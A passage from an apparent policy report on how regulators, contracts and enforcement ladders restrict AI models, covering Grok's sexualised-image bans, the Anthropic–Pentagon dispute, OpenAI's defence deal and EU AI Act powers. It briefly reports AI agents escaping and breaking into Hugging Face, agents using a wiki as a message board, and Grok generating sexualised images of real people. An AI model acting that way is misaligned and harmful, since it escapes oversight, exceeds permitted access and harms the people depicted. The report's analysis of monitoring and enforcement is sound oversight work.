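Indonesia blocked access entirely around 10 January, followed by Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three lifted their blocks within about three weeks, relying largely on what the company told the authorities.

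The Philippines took five days to lift its ban on Grok. Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reports that the developer, xAI, promised to remove Grok's image-manipulation tools. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) describes safeguards that sound weaker, namely tighter limits on prompts about real people and stricter enforcement of the usage policy. Several agencies carried out a technical assessment, and one official said that they had checked the safeguards and were satisfied. But the responsible department relied on information from xAI to conclude that the immediate problem was solved.

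Malaysia restored access on 23 January, two days after meeting X's representatives. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator relied on the company's "initial confirmation" that the safeguards were in place and promised to keep monitoring. It did not say what the safeguards were.

Indonesia attached the clearest conditions when it let Grok resume. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that X Corp gave a written commitment. A ministry official called it the basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision. According to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026), the company listed stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter enforcement and an incident procedure. AFP reported that the ministry could suspend Grok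 again if it found violations. "Stronger safeguards" are harder for officials to check than Meta's commitment to the EU, where they can count the clicks.

After the changes, Grok's public account on X no longer produced sexualised images at the earlier rate, but the Grok chatbot still complied with most test requests. Nine Reuters reporters in the US and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person in the picture was particularly vulnerable. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, the chatbot complied with 29 of 43 requests.

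Grok's compliance rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with samples this small the drop could easily be chance. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or test Grok from the three countries that had blocked it, so the results don't prove that X broke its promises there. They show that the fault could be corrected, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. They also give good reason to doubt the company's assurances, which Malaysia and the Philippines had accepted only days before the second round.

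*Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a similar result from a think tank, which analysed a collection of users' Grok content from mid-January and found that the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available. The attorneys general had asked about both new and existing images because blocking new ones does not remove those already made.

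The blocks probably helped to get written promises from the company, but they cannot explain all its changes, because the paywall came first. Slower pressure also produced results. By October, while Ofcom's investigation of X was still open, the company had stopped UK users of the standalone chatbot from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

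### The request to limit Mythos

The US government has also restricted a model without using any legal power. Earlier in 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, officials apparently feared that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve both more customers and the government.

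Nobody had accused Anthropic of a breach, and the request did not affect existing customers, so the restriction was mild. It was also quick. But the White House had no specific authority to block a deployment and had stated no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that risked worsening its already poor relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former adviser to that administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

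The two reasons also needed separating. Keeping hacking tools away from criminals protects public safety, whereas the worry about capacity was partly about the government's own supply. Under a test like the EU's, officials would have had to name a danger and an infringement, and the worry about capacity would hardly have counted. Anthropic would also have had a formal decision to challenge. However, an authority couldn't use a power that requires an infringement against a dangerous model whose provider had broken no rule.

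### Costs, mistakes and evasion

Much of the harm from a restriction falls on customers. O'Brien and his co-authors note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. But withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies have built into their systems could endanger lives. The remedy is to arrange a fallback in advance, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and to keep critical customers connected for longer where that is safe. Contracts should also allow for emergency restrictions, because otherwise a provider that has guaranteed a level of availability will be under pressure to bring a dangerous model back too soon.

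A provider that restricts its own system may also lose customers to a competitor whose model has the same fault. This is one reason to let an outside authority impose the restriction, since it can apply the same rule to both companies.

Some restrictions will turn out to be mistakes; the stray connections, for instance, might be a logging error. O'Brien and his co-authors recommend a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for drastic responses, and warn that staff who see too many false alarms stop taking alerts seriously.

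If the coding agent in the earlier example stayed offline for thirty nights instead of one, the cost to customers would rise to $1.5 million. If the longer cutoff still prevented only $950,000 of damage, the probability of a breach needed to justify it would rise from 5 percent to about 61 percent. An interim measure should therefore lapse after a short period unless the authority renews it on better evidence.

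Users can get around many restrictions. Someone whose account is blocked can open another, and most national blocks can be bypassed with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from a different country. Users may also switch to a less restricted version of the same product. Branch criticised the Grok changes as a patchwork because the standalone site and app still produced sexualised images. An enforcer should list every route to the model before restricting any of them. Compute providers can help, since most large deployments run on their machines. They can check who is renting large amounts of computing power, help to trace a harmful deployment and switch it off.

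None of these restrictions work well once a developer has published a model's weights. O'Brien and his co-authors exclude open-weight models from their scheme because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable on them. A person who runs a copy on their own machine has no account to block and can delete any filter or rate limit. When the developer releases a corrected version, users can keep the faulty one. The same problems arise if someone steals a closed model's weights.

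The developer can still stop distributing the model, download sites can remove it, and compute providers can refuse to run it at scale. An authority can also order a known deployer, such as the bank, to stop using its copy. These measures would reduce the number of people who use the model, but they would not stop a small group with its own hardware and a reason to hide.

An open model can also undermine restrictions on closed ones. In another invented scenario in *Deployment corrections*, people use a leaked model to devise attacks on the filters of a more capable commercial model. The company cannot repair the filters fast enough and has to withdraw its product. Even without such attacks, restricting a closed model achieves less once an open one can do the same things. If a capability is too dangerous to leave in circulation, the authority has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

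## Enforcing terms by contract along the supply chain

When a commercial AI deployment goes wrong, a supplier or customer usually acts before a public authority does. It may need only a contract clause and a way to switch the system off, whereas the authority needs a legal power to restrict the system. How well this works depends on what the supplier or customer can observe and how much money it loses by acting.

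### What each company can see and switch off

The coding agent's supply chain runs from the compute provider to the model provider, then to the bank and the bank's programmers. It would also include an app store if the agent were offered as a phone app.

| | Can observe | Can cut off | Would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Who rents the machines and how heavily they run, but usually not the sessions | Everything on those machines | A very large tenant |
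| Model provider | Prompts, outputs and connections, if it runs the model itself | A feature, an account or the whole product | The customer's fees |
| Deployer | Its own sessions, settings and network traffic | Its own use | The agent's work, plus the cost of replacing it |
| App store | The app, its listing and users' complaints | New downloads and updates | Its commission |
| End user | Their own sessions | Their own use | A useful tool |

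A compute provider acting alone would have to stop a million sessions a month to stop ten that breach the terms, so it is more useful as a backstop. For example, the provider's contract could require it to suspend a named customer within a day or lose the machines. The provider can also check a model before running it. Cloud companies and the Department of Defense test each new Claude model that Anthropic supplies for US defence systems before anyone may use it in operations.

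A provider that runs the model on its own servers is usually in the best position to notice a breach. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring system, and Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test on an incident it already knew about, and the system covers only training, testing and internal use, so the result doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would notice a breach by a customer. It does suggest that detection can take minutes when one company holds all the records. A provider may see nothing if the model runs on somebody else's network.

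### Tools in the contract

Anthropic's usage policy forbids "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Other contract clauses determine what happens when a customer ignores such a policy.

An audit right lets one party inspect the other's records. The inspector doesn't necessarily need access to the model itself. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, check an AI system's logs against written rules in three steps. They first translate the rule into temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. A language model then labels the events in the log, and an ordinary program checks whether their sequence satisfies the rule. For the coding agent, one rule might be:

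□(filter off → (no connection 𝒰 filter on))

The box means "always" and 𝒰 means "until", so whenever the filter goes down, the agent must not open any connection until the filter is back. In the paper's experiments, this method found more violations than language models that judged the logs directly, even when a small model did the labelling. The language models did worse as the relevant events got further apart and the number of rules grew. However, the method needs complete logs and events that a labeller can recognise. It would be hard to write a similar formula for "mass surveillance".

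A cure period gives the party in breach time to fix the problem. This is fair to a bank whose staff loosened the address list by mistake, but the bank accounts for eight stray sessions a month, so a ten-day cure period would probably allow two or three more. The contract should therefore let the provider cut the agent's internet access immediately and apply the cure period only to termination. Termination is a poor first response because the provider would lose the customer and might also lose its right to inspect the bank's records.

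An agreed damages clause sets in advance what a party owes for a breach. At $5,000 per stray session, the bank would owe $40,000 a month, and the provider would not have to prove what each session cost it. Courts in common-law countries won't enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, so the parties can't set an arbitrarily large sum to deter breaches.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. Alamdari and her co-authors mention a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot. An airline in that position can recover the money from its supplier only if the contract allows it. Suppliers often exclude losses that the customer caused by breaking the usage policy, so recovery can depend on who was at fault for the breach.

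### What counts of banned accounts leave out

Some providers publish how many accounts they have banned, how many users appealed and how many appeals succeeded. These figures show that a provider enforces its policy against some users, but they are a poor measure of compliance because a rise in bans could mean more abuse, better detection or a stricter policy, and one person may hold many accounts.

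Appeals are also difficult to interpret. If a provider bans 100,000 accounts, 4,000 users appeal and 200 win, the provider could report that it reversed only 0.2 percent of its bans, while a critic could reply that 5 percent of the appeals it examined succeeded. Neither figure shows how many of the other 96,000 users had done nothing wrong but opened a new account instead of appealing. Large customers, such as banks, may not appear in the count at all, because a provider is more likely to phone them about a problem than to ban them.

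### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two contract terms in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the department. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

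In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

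The department held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that if a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful uses, the military cannot be sure what it can rely on. This is a serious objection, and it would apply to almost any usage policy stricter than the law.

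The department wanted different terms, though the judge did not find that it had broken the existing ones. It could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to the department's terms. He threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

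The department designated Anthropic under two statutes in early March, which led to two court cases with different outcomes. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The statute before her concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She also found that officials had punished the company for criticising them and had denied it a hearing beforehand. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

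The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more deferential and in April refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted wartime procurement with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

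The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying she would limit "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could otherwise label as a risk any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

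The courts also emphasised different kinds of control. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter, shut down or observe a model once it is installed on defence systems. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit was satisfied by Anthropic's role in training the model and its ability to supply updates.

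On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

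The designation stands for now and bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it does not cover the rest of the federal government. The department enforces the designation partly by contract. A standard procurement clause forbids contractors to use excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract", and companies across the defence industry have received requests to certify that they don't use Claude. It is unclear whether the clause covers, say, an accounting tool built on Claude, so the National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products altogether.

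Michael has not softened his criticism of Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him on 20 November as complaining that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. But according to the court record, only the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were in dispute by the end of the negotiations.

### OpenAI's contract with the same customer

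OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

The wording looks weaker than Anthropic's terms. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction adds little if those rules permit a weapon to act alone. An amendment of 2 March prohibits "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The amendment is more specific than the original text, but an enforcer would have to prove intent.

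OpenAI argues that later changes in the law could not loosen these limits because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. But the published clauses include a date that clearly fixes the version only for the directive on autonomous weapons, not for "applicable law" or "Department policy".

The technical arrangements look stronger. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters, and can update the classifiers (programs that flag suspect requests). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. Anthropic had much less technical oversight. Its defence models record a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published.

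OpenAI says this set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It could probably detect a crude breach, such as a request to compile files on named American protesters. It would have more trouble with an analyst who uploads a million phone records without saying whose they are. Cloud-only operation also gives less protection against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. It rules out running a model on a disconnected drone, but a model in a data centre could still select targets and transmit them.

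People outside the two organisations would find a breach even harder to verify. An OpenAI engineer who noticed one could report it to cleared colleagues but could not lawfully publish the classified evidence. The department controls the network and grants the clearances. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a breach, but it would have to decide whether to do that to a customer that had just made an example of OpenAI's competitor.

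A better contract would give a cleared inspector, whom neither party could dismiss alone, the right to read the classifier alerts or risk scores. The inspector could then tell both parties whether a breach had occurred, without revealing the operation.

OpenAI's stronger safeguards could also become a legal liability. If training a model to refuse tasks is manipulation, then running and updating live filters on a customer's requests could be too. The National Law Review warns that under the ruling, a software company might be a supply chain risk just because it can cut off a customer for non-payment. The department agreed to OpenAI's filters, so it has no present reason to object, but it also worked with Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year before objecting to them.

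### Whether contracts are enough

Suppose the provider earns $30,000 a month from the bank, and the bank's stray sessions cause an expected $100,000 of harm to the owners of websites the agent enters. A provider that considers only money will suspend the bank if the harm it would otherwise have to pay for exceeds the income it would lose. If it had to pay for 10 percent of the harm, suspending the bank would save it $10,000 but lose it $30,000, so it would keep the customer. If it had to pay for half, it would save $50,000 and so would suspend the bank.

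The bank may also switch to a competitor. If there is a 60 percent chance that it moves to an agent with the same fault, suspension prevents only $40,000 of the harm on average. The Department of Defense had a new supplier on the day it broke with Anthropic, but it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. According to Freedom Bunker, it used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Customers with that much software to replace have a reason to negotiate, at least for a while.

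The website owners aren't parties to the contract, so they can't demand an audit and receive none of the agreed damages. The Americans whom Anthropic's surveillance clause was meant to protect were in the same position. They could not have sued to keep the clause if Anthropic had given it up, and they would probably never have learned of a breach.

A powerful customer can also retaliate. Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million, but it told the court that all the government measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had done so much damage, since investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion by then. Lin answered that her injunction had held off the worst of the damage. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul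 dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier under the same threat would probably have signed.

Even so, contracts have advantages over regulation. A regulator has to write rules for thousands of products, while the provider and the bank can agree on a list of approved addresses and change it next week. Contracts can also be enforced quickly. The agency that buys software for the US government suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform on the day of Trump's order, while Ofcom's investigation of X was still open after nine months. But the agencies could act that fast partly because nobody gave Anthropic a hearing, and Lin later ruled that several of their orders were unlawful.

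Contracts are therefore most reliable for breaches like the bank's, where the provider can see the sessions and can afford to lose the customer. For other breaches, legislators could require providers to suspend customers when the breach is serious enough, so that large customers don't get more lenient treatment. They could also forbid government customers from punishing a supplier for enforcing a lawful term in good faith. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading of the statute, suppliers would get part of that protection without a new law.

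## Raising the response step by step

A provider that catches a customer breaking its terms can warn the customer, suspend them or end the contract. A regulator usually has more options, from a phone call to a ban, and must decide which to use first and when to move on to the next. An enforcement ladder puts these responses in order of severity and sets rules for moving up and down.

### Persuasion first

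The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the best-known account of such a ladder in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew it as a pyramid because they expected regulators to settle most cases at the bottom. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. If the company repairs the fault, the regulator steps back down.

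Part of the reasoning comes from game theory. Ayres and Braithwaite built on a model by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a company either complies or evades and a regulator is either lenient or strict. If they meet only once, the company gains by evading and the regulator gains by being strict, which leads to evasion and expensive enforcement. If they meet repeatedly, the regulator can do better with tit for tat, staying lenient until the company evades, then turning strict, and forgiving the company once it complies again.

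Persuasion alone would fail against a company that cares only about money. But a regulator that punishes every breach spends a lot on litigation and antagonises companies that meant to comply. Under the pyramid, the bank that loosened its address list by mistake gets a chance to fix it, and knows the response could escalate if it doesn't.

The empirical evidence for step-by-step escalation is mixed. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) followed Australian nursing homes over two inspections. Compliance improved where inspectors condemned the breach but treated the managers with respect. It fell where inspectors stigmatised the managers, and fell by less where they simply tolerated the breach. This supports a mix of firmness and forgiveness, but the study tested inspectors' attitudes more than the full sequence of escalating responses.

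Nielsen and Parker (2009) tested tit for tat more directly in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, which surveyed large Australian businesses about their dealings with the competition regulator. They found little sign that the regulator used tit for tat, and only slight evidence that the approach improved behaviour. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) found that Dutch food inspectors disagreed about how to treat the same case. Businesses also experienced the inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be, so a company may take a friendly warning as a threat.

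In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) object that a regulator shouldn't start at the bottom of the ladder when the next breach could be a catastrophe, or when it already knows that persuasion won't work. They add that stepping down is difficult after a punishment has soured relations. If two companies commit the same breach and only one argues with the regulator, a ladder based on "cooperation" could also unfairly punish that company for defending itself. A regulator can reduce this problem by tying each step to something it can verify, such as a missed deadline or a false statement.

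A handful of advanced AI providers will deal with the same regulators for years, which fits one condition of the theory well. It is much less certain whether regulators can tell if a provider is cooperating.

### Coloured findings at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a more mechanical ladder, its action matrix, since 2000. Inspectors grade each significant fault green, white, yellow or red. Where they can calculate the risk, a fault turns white when it adds one in a million to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000. Performance indicators that operators report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, also get colours. The NRC then uses the colours to place each plant in one of the matrix's five columns.

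| Column | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything green | Routine inspection; the operator corrects minor faults itself |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two whites | An extra inspection of how the operator found and corrected the cause |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow, or three whites in the same area of safety | A broader inspection, which also looks for related faults |
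| 4. Multiple or repetitive degradation | One red, several yellows, or an area that stays degraded for more than a year | A plant-wide inspection, usually with formal commitments or an order |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer trusts the plant's margin of safety | The plant may not operate; the NRC can change, suspend or revoke its licence |

To move back down, the operator analyses the cause, corrects it and tells the NRC that it is ready for the extra inspection. Under the traditional rule, a finding counts against the plant for at least four quarters, and for longer if the inspectors aren't satisfied.

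This differs from Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid because the NRC escalates its response on evidence of risk, even if a plant's managers cooperate. Operators can work out in advance how the NRC will respond to a yellow finding. NRC staff can depart from the matrix, but they need approval from the agency's most senior staff official, which makes it harder to treat a favoured company leniently.

The matrix can be slow. In March 2013 a lifting rig collapsed at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant and dropped a generator part weighing about 500 tons, killing a worker. The NRC moved the plant into the fourth column only in March 2015, after yellow findings for the accident and for poor flood barriers. The plant returned to the first column in June 2018.

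A stepped response also depends on what inspectors measure. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had good grades in early 2002, when workers discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

Anyone with the logs can count the sessions in which the coding agent connects to unlisted addresses, but AI engineers have no accepted way to convert a rate of one such session in 100,000 into a yearly chance of serious damage. A regulator could still use colours, but would have to base them on judgement, like the severity scores for the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents.

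### Driverless cars in California

California's new rules for autonomous vehicles are closer to what an AI regulator might use, because they cover software that companies keep changing. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them on 28 April 2026. The ladder has four main steps:

1. A police officer who sees a driverless car commit a traffic violation can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. This has been possible since 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Covington, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.
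2. The DMV investigates. It can send a Preliminary Information Notice, which obliges the manufacturer to supply information about violations, risky behaviour or operations outside its permit.
3. The DMV limits the fleet's size, locations or speed, or the weather in which it may drive, if public safety requires it.
4. The DMV suspends or revokes the permit, for example because the cars pose an "unreasonable risk" or an imminent hazard.

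The third step, a restriction aimed at a specific danger, is the main advance for enforcement. The California DMV can now impose such restrictions, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If autonomous cars misread the road in fog, for example, the DMV can bar them from driving in fog.

The DMV had already tried something like this informally with Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, after several crashes in San Francisco, including one with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

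On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed video only up to the first stop and didn't mention the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency. The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the misrepresentation.

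Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play it but a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had described the dragging aloud. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report about the crash.

Cruise's withholding of facts probably changed the DMV's response. Cruise had hidden a dangerous manoeuvre that might have justified a suspension by itself, and the DMV could no longer trust what the company told it. A fleet limit works only if the regulator can believe the company's account of what its fleet is doing, so the DMV had good reason to skip the intermediate steps.

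The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for reinstatement but set no date for it. Cruise had not resumed driverless service when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

Under the 2026 rules, a manufacturer also needs a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, and must supply further test mileage and safety evidence. Under a similar rule, the coding agent's June update would have needed approval before customers received it. There is little experience with the new graduated responses so far, and Covington reports that the Teamsters union has promised to challenge the rules in court.

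### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable set of powers over providers of general-purpose models:

1. *Information request.* Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. A complaint from a company that builds on the model can prompt a request. So can an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, needs a simple majority of the panel.
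2. *Evaluation.* Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.
3. *Structured dialogue.* The AI Office may hold formal talks with the provider before it asks for access to the model or requests a measure.
4. *Binding commitments.* For a model with systemic risk, the Commission can close the case by making the provider's promises binding.
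5. *Measures.* Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
6. *Fines.* Article 101 covers infringements, refusal of access, failure to carry out a measure, and false or incomplete answers.

The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 allows evaluators to access the model's weights and the machines that host it, including everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests, so the provider can't learn from the logs what the testers are looking for.

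The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can fine a provider for a misleading answer to the first request. The European Commission's text of Article 93 allows an order to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and recall requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, that clause would let the Commission recall a model without testing it first, although the Commission would struggle to defend that as proportionate. In an emergency, it can also use the interim measures described earlier.

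The Commission closes the proceedings if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen them if the provider breaks its binding commitments, the measures don't work, the Commission relied on false or incomplete information, or the model's systemic risk changes significantly. The false or incomplete information ground would fit a case like Cruise's. Article 93 sets no test for ending a restriction, so a provider that has lost access to the market must find one in the Commission's decision or negotiate one.

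A provider can't easily escape a fine by prolonging the talks. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose one, and each information request, request for access, invitation to dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would apply to AI from Google and Meta, with the same limit and six steps that restart the period. These rules preserve the Commission's power to impose fines, but they don't make it act sooner.

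### What the EU has done since August 2026

The powers took effect on 2 August, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

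One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the first set went to about ten companies and the second to about twenty, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation, so the first formal step still included some persuasion.

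*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the Commission started to mention heavier sanctions in September. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 11 September Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

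The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page says the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Virkkunen then confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both American companies. Citing the Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. If so, the AI Office followed Ayres and Braithwaite's recommendation by moving to a binding request after a voluntary one fell short.

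On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions while it was still analysing their answers to the first. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen concedes that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

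Ninety-six days after its powers began, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. It does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation, binding commitments, a restriction or a fine under these articles since then. Staffing may partly explain this. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that fewer than a third of the office's staff worked on AI safety.

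The Commission may also have to defend its jurisdiction. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far its powers extend. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers models in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide. The coding agent is already on the market, so its provider could not rely on the research exemption.

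### A ladder for the coding agent

Suppose a regulator has allowed the provider to sell the coding agent on condition that the agent connects only to listed addresses. The steps below draw on California's 72-hour reply deadline, the NRC's fixed triggers and the EU's power to reopen a case. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Trigger | Response and deadline | Way down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | One confirmed connection to an unlisted address | The provider preserves the logs, replies within 72 hours and corrects the fault within 14 days | The regulator closes the case after 30 days without a stray session |
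| 2. Investigation | A late or incomplete reply, or a stray session after day 14 | The provider hands over logs, filter settings and model versions within 7 days; the regulator decides within 30 days | Return to step 1 once the cause is known and the provider has a dated repair plan |
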